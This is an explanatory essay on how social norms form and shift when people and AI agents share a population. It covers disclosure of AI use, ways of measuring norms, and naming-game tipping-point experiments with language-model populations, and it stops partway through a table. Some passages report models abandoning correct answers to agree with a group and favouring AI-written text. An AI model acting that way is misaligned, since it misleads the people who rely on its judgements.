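# How Social Norms Change When People and AI Agents Live in the Same Population

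## Social norms and mixed populations of people and AI agents

A social norm, such as returning a favour, is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve or disapprove accordingly. Philosophers and social scientists learned most of what they know about norms from groups of people only. Many groups are now mixed populations, in which people and AI agents interact and can influence one another. An AI agent is a program that acts on its own in an interaction. Some agents are bots that follow a fixed rule, while others run on a language model, an AI system that learns to continue text from large amounts of it and is then trained further to answer and act as wanted. The agents learn norms from people and people adjust to the agents, so the norms can shift.

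### Saying that AI wrote it

Offices have no settled rule yet about whether to mention that AI helped write a message. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes what can happen to people who do. In spring 2026, the software company showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email, a summary of a business proposal, from the same fictional colleague. A short note explained how the colleague had done the work, and only some versions mentioned AI. Participants who read about the AI rated the colleague ten times lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. The second figure is easier to interpret, since a tenfold rise can start from very little. A good reason for using AI helped somewhat. Ratings for effort rose from 45% to 56% when the colleague had used it to support the team and the client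 instead of to save time, but colleagues who didn't mention AI still did much better.

Participants also described their own team's attitude to AI, from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Where teams celebrated AI, the charge of laziness almost disappeared, and participants rated the colleague who disclosed as more efficient than the one who did not. Atlassian concludes that culture is the fix, but the evidence for this is limited because nobody assigned workers to teams at random, and people who like AI may simply gather in teams that celebrate it. Still, how harshly people judge the same admission about the same email seems to vary greatly between teams.

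In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short hypothetical scenarios and found that readers thought disclosing AI use was more necessary than writers did. The gap widened when the writer had let the AI take the lead, because readers then thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. Some writers expect disapproval if they disclose. One worker in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) avoids the subject with older colleagues, who "look down on generative AI". A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) was careful about disclosing for a similar reason, saying, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

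It is unclear how many people hide their AI use at work. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 workers, nearly 80% said they were entirely open about it with managers and peers. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a survey with a much gloomier result, but the company behind that survey sells access to AI models and did not disclose how it chose its sample. Atlassian's figure deserves more weight, although people who hide their AI use from colleagues may also hide it from pollsters.

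### Expectations and sanctions

Someone deciding whether to mention the AI has to guess what colleagues do and what they think one should do. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) bases its account of social norms on this distinction. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group actually do ("most people here don't mention it"). A normative expectation is a belief about what they think one ought to do ("they would think I should have said so"). On Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform *on condition that* they hold both expectations about a sufficiently large part of the group, and how large differs from person to person. A change in these expectations therefore changes conduct even if nobody's private opinion changes.

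Private opinion can be a poor guide to a group's norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The same could happen in an office where everyone uses AI and nobody privately minds, but each person is convinced that the others do.

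The two kinds of expectation can also conflict. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, participants decided how to split money with someone who had no say. Some first learned what earlier participants had done, some learned what earlier participants thought one ought to do, and some learned both. Either kind of information influenced people's choices when there was no conflict, but when the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference. This is one laboratory game, but it gives a reason to think AI agents could change norms, because an agent that acts in plain view provides evidence about what is done, regardless of what anyone thinks ought to be done.

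Sanctions maintain expectations. A sanction is any reaction, from a fine to silence, that leaves people worse off for breaking a norm or better off for following it. Bicchieri lists praise, status and reputation among the rewards, and ridicule and ostracism among the penalties. The low ratings in Atlassian's experiment also sanction the person who discloses. So in most of these offices, the sanction supports a norm of keeping quiet, which is the opposite of what Fang and colleagues' readers want.

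Fear of sanctions cannot fully explain why people conform to norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. Punishing others also takes effort and can cause trouble for the punisher, so each member of a group has a reason to leave it to someone else.

### Habits, conventions and norms

Something that a whole group does can be a habit rather than a norm. Brushing teeth in the morning is a habit because most people do it and would carry on if they learned that their neighbours had stopped.

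A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem, which each person follows because the others do. Driving on the right is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the analysis that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. A regularity in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
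- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all but one at least are conforming;
- there is some alternative regularity that everyone would have preferred in the same way, had the others been following that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The last condition on the list makes conventions arbitrary. For example, where everyone drives on the right, driving on the left would have worked just as well.

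A social norm usually requires people to do something they would rather not do. Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions by who loses when someone deviates. A person who greets strangers in the wrong way mostly embarrasses himself, whereas a person who breaks a norm of cooperation leaves everyone else worse off. By this standard, a rule that people should disclose AI use would be a norm, because disclosure hurts the sender's reputation and benefits the reader, who learns what needs checking. Readers can lose a good deal without it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received "workslop", poor AI output that a colleague passes on as finished work. Those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

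The boundaries between habits, conventions and norms are not sharp. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because once everybody expects and wants conformity, people start to reproach those who deviate. Margaret Gilbert objected that a mere tendency is not enough, because a convention already implies that one *should* conform. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves, so some apparent habits may be conventions. Anyone trying to forecast a change can set most of this aside and ask what people would do if they believed that others had stopped. If the behaviour were a habit, they would mostly carry on as before. If it were a convention, they would switch as soon as enough others did, and if it were a norm, their choice would also depend on whether they still expected disapproval. Observing behaviour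 will not distinguish the three, so a test for a norm has to measure people's expectations.

### Why norms can change abruptly

Bicchieri uses game theory to explain why a group can have more than one stable outcome. The table below applies this argument to two colleagues who both use AI. It ranks the four possible outcomes for one of them, first without a disclosure norm and then with one.

| You | Your colleague | Without the norm | With the norm |
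|---|---|---|---|
| disclose | discloses | second best | best |
| disclose | keeps quiet | worst | worst |
| keep quiet | discloses | best | third best |
| keep quiet | keeps quiet | third best | second best |

Without the norm, keeping quiet is the better choice whatever the colleague does, so both keep quiet, although each would prefer that both disclosed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With the norm, keeping quiet while others disclose brings disapproval, so disclosing becomes the better choice if the colleague discloses. Keeping quiet is still better if the colleague keeps quiet. Both disclosing and both keeping quiet are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither gains by changing their choice alone. Bicchieri concludes that wherever a norm exists, either everybody follows it or nobody does.

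In a larger group, the same logic produces sudden shifts. Suppose each of ten colleagues will disclose if at least six others do. If seven disclose today, the other three will join them, but if only five do, those five will soon give up. A difference of two people determines whether everyone discloses or no one does, even though nobody's values have changed. Suppose the group also includes two AI agents that always label their messages. If people count the agents among the "others", the five see six others disclosing, so they continue and the rest of the office joins them. If people ignore the agents, the five still give up. In real groups, thresholds vary and people misjudge what others do, but these sudden shifts are why researchers look for a tipping point, the share of committed members above which a whole group changes its behaviour.

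The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of newcomers changing a norm. A lone thief who enters a strictly honest community meets hostility or exclusion. But if a large group of thieves moves in, people gradually stop expecting honesty from one another and lose their reason to be honest, so the norm dissolves. A norm does not end just because it is harmful, however. Corruption can persist even when it takes a society to the brink of collapse, because each person still expects everyone else to be corrupt.

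### How people and AI influence each other

Mixed populations are now common, at least at work. *AI at Work, Quantified* summarises a Gallup poll in which half of American workers had used AI at work at least a few times in the past year. Atlassian found that 94% of knowledge workers, a much narrower group, had used it in the past month. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a March 2026 survey of 2,021 Americans, in which half of the employed people who had used AI that week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. These figures count people who use AI, not agents that act for themselves. They also leave out indirect exposure, such as when someone who never uses a chatbot reads email that colleagues wrote with one.

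*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme for studying mixed populations of people and AI agents. Social physics applies the mathematics of large interacting systems to societies. The programme's six parts cover how cooperation, fairness and trust evolve among people and machines; how machines produce and pass on culture; how language and behaviour change together; what happens when people delegate decisions to AI; how people and machines reach judgements differently; and how AI development and regulation affect each other. Much of the paper consists of questions, but it also gathers evidence on how people and AI influence each other.

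People shape AI in three main ways. A language model first learns from text that people wrote, which includes much praise, blame and apology. Developers then collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train it towards the answers people prefer. Finally, some agents adapt to their users as they interact with them. Developers build these systems using the first two steps, so there is little doubt that those steps influence what the systems do. It is much less certain which norms an agent picks up and whether it applies them in the right group.

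In the other direction there are four routes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots that behaved at random significantly improved coordination among people in a network. In some mathematical models, a few agents that always cooperate are enough to stabilise cooperation, but in another, the rest of the population cooperated less once the agents seemed cooperative enough. Experiments with people have likewise found players who were keen to exploit machines.

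The evidence that AI advice affects social norms is mostly indirect. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game". A language model that helps with a decision also has to describe it, and Han and colleagues infer that its wording will affect which choices people regard as acceptable. This is plausible, but the experiment did not involve AI.

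In experiments, people behaved better in some cases and worse in others when an agent acted on their behalf. They bargained more fairly through an agent that they had programmed in advance. Groups that had to reach a shared target or risk a loss also succeeded more often when their members delegated. In other experiments, delegation led to more dishonesty, and people preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to. Committing in advance seems to help people keep to a plan, while acting through a machine seems to make them more comfortable with cheating.

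*Sanctioning.* Han and colleagues' evidence on sanctioning comes from models, in which agents that cooperate preferentially with people who have a good reputation can set off large-scale cooperation. Machines could matter a lot here because an automated moderator does not face the personal consequences that make people reluctant to reprimand each other. But a sanction works only if people recognise it as one, and it is unclear whether people can learn what the group thinks from a machine's reprimand.

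Most of these results concern whether people coordinated, cooperated, shared or cheated. A norm has changed only if people's expectations have changed as well as their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relatively few laboratory studies measure normative expectations directly, even among people. An experiment may therefore show that people copy a bot without showing normalisation, which is a rise in how common or acceptable they believe the behaviour to be.

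Researchers have rarely measured the full loop, in which people's conduct shapes an AI system, the system changes people's conduct, and the changed conduct goes into the next round of training. The nearest familiar case is the recommender system, which influences what its users will like later and then learns from what they like. That loop involves tastes, and norms may behave differently. Han and colleagues list how short experiments relate to long-run change as an open question. The full loop is hard to measure partly because a laboratory session may last an hour, while developers retrain models over months and an office may take years to settle its customs.

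Han and colleagues also point out that existing models usually treat artificial agents as independent of one another. In practice, one company may own many agents and be able to change how they all behave with a single update, which makes them quite unlike the newcomers described in existing theories of norms.

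## Checking whether a shared behaviour is a social norm

Researchers have to show that a norm existed before they can claim that machines changed it. If everyone in an office labels their AI-written text, they might do so because colleagues expect it, or because the email program adds the label by default. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring people's expectations, or by intervening in the group and observing how it responds. Intervening also works with AI agents, which may not have any expectations to measure.

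### Asking people about their expectations

*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) is a guide for organisations that try to end child marriage. A father may marry off his daughter at fifteen because a younger bride needs a smaller dowry, because he thinks it right, because other fathers do it, or because he expects others to condemn him if he waits. Surveys usually cover what people know, approve of and do, so they miss the last two reasons. Bicchieri and colleagues therefore also ask the father to guess how many of 100 young married women in his community married before 18, which gives his empirical expectation. To get his normative expectation, they ask him to guess how many of 100 older men there think such marriages are good. The practice is a social norm if fathers act on both expectations, and a moral rule if they act on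 their own moral views.

People may guess carelessly, so the guide suggests a small reward for accuracy, such as a pound of dried figs. They may also lie about themselves. To reduce this, researchers can ask each person to toss a coin in secret, then say "yes" if it lands tails and tell the truth if it lands heads. A "yes" then doesn't reveal a person's true answer, and the true share of "no" is about double the share that researchers hear. This method could help estimate how many people hide their AI use at work. If 15% said "no" to "Are you always open about your AI use at work?", about 30% would be hiding it.

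Even accurate answers show only that expectations and behaviour go together. To find out whether expectations *cause* the behaviour, researchers have to change the expectations. In Bicchieri and Xiao's money-splitting experiment, some participants learned that 60% of an earlier group had shared roughly equally, and others that 60% had kept nearly everything. Both statements were true, but they described different sessions. Raising a participant's estimate of how many others shared fairly from 45% to 50% made that participant about 6% more likely to share fairly. Researchers can't run such an experiment on marriages, so Bicchieri and colleagues recommend giving respondents short stories about an invented father and asking what he will do. The stories differ in what his neighbours do or approve of. This method assumes that respondents put themselves in the father's place, so their answers are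 weaker evidence than a real change in behaviour.

### Paying people to match each other's ratings

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured norms without asking for anyone's own opinion. Participants read about a situation, such as finding a wallet in a coffee shop, and a list of things the finder could do. They rate each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, and earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action is the most common one in the session. The best guide to winning the bonus is not a participant's private opinion but whatever everyone knows that everyone thinks, which is roughly what a norm is. The scale has no neutral option because participants could otherwise match each other by all choosing the middle.

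Krupka and Weber tested the task on two versions of a game in which one player decides how to split $10. In the first, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away; in the second, both players start with $5 and the decider can give or take. The possible outcomes are identical. They scored the ratings of 199 people from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Leaving the other player with $2 scored −0.44 when it meant giving $2, but −0.67 when it meant taking $3. If people care about norms, more of them should split equally in the second version. A separate group played the game, and among those who left the other player with no more than half, 17% split equally in the first version and 37% in the second.

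The ratings can also be used to estimate how much following a norm is worth to people in money. Krupka and Weber assumed that people value an action at βπ + γN, where π is the money it brings them, N is its rating, and β and γ are the weights they give to each. The players' choices gave estimates of 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. N is 2 higher for the best rating than for the worst, so choosing an action with the best rating over one with the worst was worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or about $5.66, to the players.

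The method has done well in checks. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gives much the same results with or without the bonus, and researchers have since used it in a public goods experiment with machine partners. But most of the checks used this same kind of splitting game, where the norms are old and familiar. Charness and colleagues warn that the task works less well when there is no norm, when there are several, or when norms are changing. This is a serious limitation for studying AI, where norms are often changing. A newer version lets each participant spread 100 tokens over the four ratings, which at least shows how unsure people are.

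### Testing the group's behaviour

An AI agent will readily say what its colleagues approve of, but its answers may have little to do with what it does. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that an agent may apologise for breaking a rule, promise to change, and then keep breaking it. The paper defines a norm by behaviour alone, as a regularity that a community maintains socially and that is one of several it could have settled on.

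A behaviour is socially maintained only if members can affect one another, each has a stake, and others can improve or worsen that stake through reward or punishment. An agent has a stake in something if it behaves differently when that thing is under threat, whether or not it feels anything. This definition leads to three tests.

| Test | What researchers do | What they conclude if it fails |
|---|---|---|
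| Variation | check whether members become more alike | there is no regularity |
| Maintenance | stop members from affecting one another's stakes, and see whether the behaviour disappears | environmental scaffolding, or an emulated regularity if a different community once maintained it |
| Repeated runs | start the group many times under similar conditions, and see whether outcomes differ | social scaffolding |

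Some shared behaviour comes from environmental scaffolding. Animals in a dry landscape, for example, would all drink at the same waterhole even if they ignored one another. A behaviour can also outlast its enforcement because members have internalised it, so one that survives the second test still counts as a social norm if the same community maintained it earlier.

High-speed trading is an example of social scaffolding. Firms compete to react first to price changes, and each firm's speed affects the others' profits. A dedicated cable cut the round trip for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The pressure is social, since a firm without rivals would have no reason to hurry. But in every such market, firms push towards the fastest speed that technology allows and never settle on a slower one.

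In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms settled on different prices. Anagnou and Salge treat this variation as the same arbitrariness found in norms. By their tests, the names that language models come to share in naming games are also norms, except in populations so large that every run ends with the same name.

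Researchers can compare similar human communities, although they can't rerun one. Across more than 300 Indian villages, landowners and labourers in the same village nearly all divided the crop on the same terms, but those terms differed between villages, even ones with similar soil and rainfall.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has 40 teams, each with eight people and four AI agents. It assigns people to teams at random, and all 160 agents run on the same model. The agents always label their AI-written text. In the first week, four of the eight people in each team do too. Two months later, seven of the eight do so in 28 of the teams, but only one of the eight does in the other 12. Counting people and agents together, the share of the company's members who label has risen modestly, from 67% to 77%, even though labelling has become less common in 12 of the teams.

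The company surveys the people first. In the 28 labelling teams, the average person guesses that six of their seven human colleagues label AI text and that five think people should. In the other 12 teams, the average guesses are one and two. About half the people in each kind of team personally favour labelling, so the teams differ in their expectations rather than their opinions. In the Krupka-Weber task, people rate how socially appropriate an action is and try to match the ratings given by others in their own kind of team. Sending unlabelled AI text scores −0.5 in the labelling teams and 0.3 in the others.

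Next, everyone reads one of four versions of a story about a new employee who has written a report with AI, and says whether she will label it. The table gives the percentage who say yes. The last column shows the company's results, and the other columns show what it would have found if labelling were something else.

| Her colleagues | Habit or moral rule | Convention | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
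| label, and think one should | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| label, but see no need to | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| don't label, but think one should | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| don't label, and see no need to | 80% | 35% | 35% |

The company then runs the behavioural tests. If a share *p* of a group does something, the variance of that behaviour is *p*(1 − *p*). Among the people in each team, the variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.11, so they pass the first test. Among the agents, the variance was already zero on the first day, so it could not fall.

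For the second test, the company picks 14 labelling teams at random and hides the sender of every message in them for a month. Labels stay visible, but nobody can praise or blame a colleague for using them. The number of people who label drops from seven to four in these teams and stays at seven in the other 14. The agents' behaviour does not change.

The 40 teams also serve as 40 runs for the third test. From similar starts, the people reached two different outcomes, while the agents reached the same one in every team. So the people in the 28 teams have a norm of labelling. To show that the agents caused it, the company would need similar teams with no agents, or with agents that don't label.

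### Mistaking a trained preference for a norm

The agents in this example labelled more consistently than the people, but they did so because of a preference they share from training, rather than a social norm. They labelled before they had met their teams, in teams where hardly anyone else did, and when nobody could praise or blame them. Because their preference has a common source, counting them as 160 members who agree gives little more evidence of a norm than counting one.

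Anagnou and Salge's main example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025). A language model that could answer a question correctly on its own often switched to a wrong answer after seeing a discussion in which every other participant gave that answer. The other participants were lines of text in a prompt and could not react to anything the model did, although its behaviour looks like a norm of agreeing with the group. Anagnou and Salge call this behaviour an emulated regularity, because it was maintained by people in the communities whose writing the model learned from, and never by the agents that now show it. Another study they discuss found that language models chose product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries written by language models more often than human raters did. A committee of such models could easily seem to have a norm of favouring AI-written work.

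Anagnou and Salge agree that training is a form of social maintenance, since people reward the answers they like, but the reward stops once the model is in use. Whether the behaviour is a social norm depends on what maintains it in the group where it now appears. This matters for forecasting because colleagues' disapproval would not stop the agents in the example from labelling, whereas a new version of the model could stop all 160 overnight. Running one agent alone, or replacing some agents with a different model, would usually reveal a trained preference.

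Agents sometimes respond to sanctions, though. In simulated meetings, five of six models agreed with their peers more often under social pressure, such as a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review. A group that could actually reward or punish such agents might turn a trained tendency into a norm.

### Whether a norm needs a sense of obligation

People who follow a norm often feel that they *ought* to, and a purely behavioural definition leaves this out. Anagnou and Salge build on the account in Westra and Andrews's *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), which considers an awkward case. When Mormon crickets run short of protein and salt, they march in huge swarms, each chasing the cricket in front and fleeing the one behind, which would otherwise eat it. Being eaten acts as a kind of punishment for falling behind, and the march counts as a normative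 regularity on Westra and Andrews's definition.

Westra and Andrews accept this result. They reply that disputes over whether chimpanzees have norms make no progress because researchers cannot agree on what the sense of obligation consists of. Some say it is a mental representation of a rule, others a feeling, and others a shared goal. Westra and Andrews would rather identify the pattern first and look for the psychology afterwards. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* likewise argues that animals have an implicit kind of norm if they comply *because* others enforce, even if the enforcers have no rule in mind. Anagnou and Salge add that, under a definition built on human psychology, machines would have norms only where they happen to work as people do. Their third test is also stricter than Westra and Andrews's definition, since it classes the march of starving crickets as social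 scaffolding if they always end up marching.

This is a good reason to begin with behaviour when studying agents, but a weaker one when studying people, because the three tests do not separate conventions from social norms. Driving on the right passes all three, though drivers may do it only to avoid a crash. To find out whether people also expect disapproval, researchers still have to measure their normative expectations.

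## Estimating how many AI agents it takes to change a behaviour

In the hypothetical company, each of the 40 teams had four agents that always labelled their text, making up a third of the team. In 28 teams, most of the people came to label theirs too. Whether a third is a lot depends on how the agents behave. Agents that show one behaviour whatever the others do form a committed minority, and for them we need to estimate the tipping point. Other agents follow what others do. They rarely start a change, but they can speed up one that others have begun, so their effect depends on how easily they join in.

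### The naming game

Most experiments on committed minorities use the naming game, in which the members of a group try to agree on what to call something. In the simplest version, which Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, each member keeps a list of names, empty at first, and the game repeats three steps:

1. Two members meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
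2. The speaker says a name picked at random from her list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer's list also has that name, both delete every other name. If not, he adds it.

Suppose Ana's list is "Mary, Lucy" and Ben's is just "Lucy". If Ana says "Lucy", both keep only "Lucy". If she says "Mary", Ben adds it to his list and may later say it to someone else. The lists grow at first and then shrink until the whole group has one name, although nobody was trying to make the group agree.

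The winning name is a convention rather than a social norm, because nobody disapproves of people who don't use it. Results from the game therefore apply most directly to other conventions, such as jargon, greetings and file formats.

A committed minority consists of members who always say the same new name and never update their lists. In simulations with rules like these, about 10% of the group was enough to replace a settled name. Researchers who observed women in corporate leadership suggested 30%, or even 40%, but they could not test this by varying the size of the minority.

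### The experiment behind the 25 per cent figure

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) did vary it, with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round the software paired members at random, and both typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to a new partner. They did not know how large the group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

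Once a group had settled on a name, planted members began typing a different one and kept typing it until the end. Participants could not tell these members from anyone else. Centola and colleagues call them confederates, not bots, but a very simple bot could do the same job. Their share was fixed within each group and ranged from 15% to 35% across groups.

In five groups, planted members made up less than 25% of the group, and all five groups kept their old name. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new one. In the other five groups, planted members made up at least 25%, and most ordinary members switched. Between 72% and 100% of them switched where the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the minority that failed. The largest minority that failed was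 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the experiment only places the tipping point between the two.

The more exact figure, a tipping point of 24.2%, comes from simulations of large groups in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). The simulated people remember the names their last 12 partners used and choose the most common one. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices.

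A simplified calculation gives the same number and shows why there is a tipping point at all. Let *c* be the share of committed members and *x* the share of names people hear that are the new one. At first *x* = *c*, since only the committed members use it. An ordinary member switches if the new name makes up most of the last 12 names heard, with a coin toss at six all. Call the probability of this *f*(*x*). Once everyone's memory has refreshed, the new share is

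*c* + (1 − *c*) *f*(*x*).

If 20% are committed, *f*(*x*) is about 1%, because few people happen to hear the new name often enough to switch. The share using it rises from 20% to 20.9% and then 21.2%, and stops just above 21%. If 25% are committed, *f*(*x*) is about 3.4%, and the share rises from 25% to 27.6%, 29.0%, 30.1%, 30.9% and 31.7%. It then speeds up until everyone uses the new name, because each person who switches makes others more likely to switch. The new name takes over only if more than 24.2% are committed.

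The same model gives very different figures under different assumptions. If people remembered only their last four partners, a little over 10% would be enough, but if they remembered their last 100, it would take 40%. If people liked the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% would be enough. The figure also depends on how people choose, and is about 10% when they pick at random from the names they know and about 24% when they pick the most common name. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal, although people often quote it as if it were. The sudden change seems more likely to carry over to other groups, where a convention could look stable with 20% of members against it and then collapse at 25%.

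### Populations made only of language models

Language models may choose names in their own way, so they have to be measured separately. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game with three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each encounter, the prompt gave an agent the rules, a randomly ordered list of letters to choose from, and a record of its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The prompt did not mention a group.

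Populations of every model settled on a single letter, and all but the oldest model did so within about 15 rounds. But some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced it in Llama 3.1 with the letters Q and M. Agents picked M 50.8% of the time on their first choice, which is close to chance, but 56.3% of the time by their third, because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore appeared in more and more successful encounters, which made it more popular still, an effect that testing one agent on its own would not have revealed.

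The bias also changes the tipping point. Ashery and colleagues let each population settle on one letter and then added committed agents that always chose the other. It took more committed agents to dislodge the letter that a model's populations favoured than the unfavoured one. Where committed agents were needed, the share required ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, which is one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their unfavoured letter without any committed agents.

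A low tipping point may therefore mean that the old convention was already unstable, rather than that the committed agents were powerful. These shares also aren't directly comparable with the 25% for people. Ashery and colleagues counted a success only when 95% of recent encounters matched after the change, within 30 rounds for most of the models. The human experiment required only that more than half of the ordinary members switch. The agents also had a memory of five encounters, whereas people behaved as if they remembered about 12.

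The outcome also becomes more predictable as a population grows. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words, for every history an agent could have. They then ran simulations from these probabilities, which let them study populations far too large to run with the models themselves. The words were pairs that touch on stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In large enough populations, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", for example, the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63% in small populations to 100% in very large ones. Some pairs reached this point with two agents and others only with about 10,000.

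In small populations, by contrast, chance and the agents' initial preferences have a large effect on the outcome. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A company that tested five such agents before deploying fifty could therefore predict the wrong outcome. The outcome also depends on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations running two of the models settled on "her" and those running the other two settled on "his", although single agents had much the same tendencies in all four.

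### Networks and deadlines

In all these experiments, any member could meet any other. Real groups have teams, managers and people who are in contact with everyone. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the recorded probabilities for the same four models to simulate 10,000 agents on networks. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention when those agents are placed at random in the network. "Favoured" means that the old convention is the word the model's populations prefer.

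| Model | Old convention | Anyone can meet anyone | Each agent has four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | favoured | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | unfavoured | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | favoured | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | unfavoured | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | favoured | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | unfavoured | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | favoured | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | unfavoured | 0.2% | 0.3% |

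Having few partners usually makes a convention easier to overturn, probably because committed agents then cluster by chance. If 10% of agents are committed, about one agent in 20 has at least two of them among its four partners. At least half of what that agent hears is the new word, so it may well switch and then influence its other partners. Llama 3.1 is an exception, and QwQ-32B showed no clear trend when the old convention was the favoured one. In the model behind Centola and colleagues' experiment, sparse networks also lower the tipping point, but only slightly, and it stays above 20%.

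The position of the committed agents matters even more. Passaro and colleagues also used a network in which most agents have a handful of partners and a few hubs have dozens. The median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. Hubs are effective mainly because they take part in so many encounters. Such networks already exist among AI agents. On Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, hundreds of thousands of them form communities with a very hierarchical structure.

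A tipping point also depends on how much time is allowed. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed members who move around a network by swapping places with their neighbours. In many of the set-ups, even small minorities converted everyone if the simulation ran long enough, so the more useful measure was how long this took. Time also matters in the human experiment, though to a lesser extent. It lasted about 45 rounds on average, and in simulations of that length a minority of 25% to 30% does not always complete the change. An estimate of the tipping point should therefore state a time limit. For example, someone running an office could ask what share of agents would change a custom within three months, because the question may have no good answer without a time limit.

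### Agents that follow the crowd

Most AI agents respond to what others do, often by doing the same, rather than repeating one behaviour forever. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured how strongly agents influence one another. They gave each agent in a group one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose between the two, until each had chosen about ten times.

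For almost every model they tested, one formula described the choices well:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

Here *m* is the number of agents who hold the first opinion minus the number who hold the other, divided by the size of the group. If 30 agents out of 50 hold the first opinion, *m* is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. P(*m*) is the probability that the next agent chooses the first opinion. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1, so P(*m*) lies between 0 and 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When β is 0, agents choose between the opinions at random with equal probability, and when it is very large, they almost always join the majority.

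If everyone chooses once, the new lead is on average 2P(*m*) − 1, which is simply tanh(β*m*). Repeating this from a lead of 0.2 gives very different results for β = 2 and β = 0.5:

| Times everyone has chosen | Lead with β = 2 | Share holding the first opinion | Lead with β = 0.5 | Share holding the first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% | 0.10 | 55% |
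| 2 | 0.64 | 82% | 0.05 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 93% | 0.02 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.01 | 51% |

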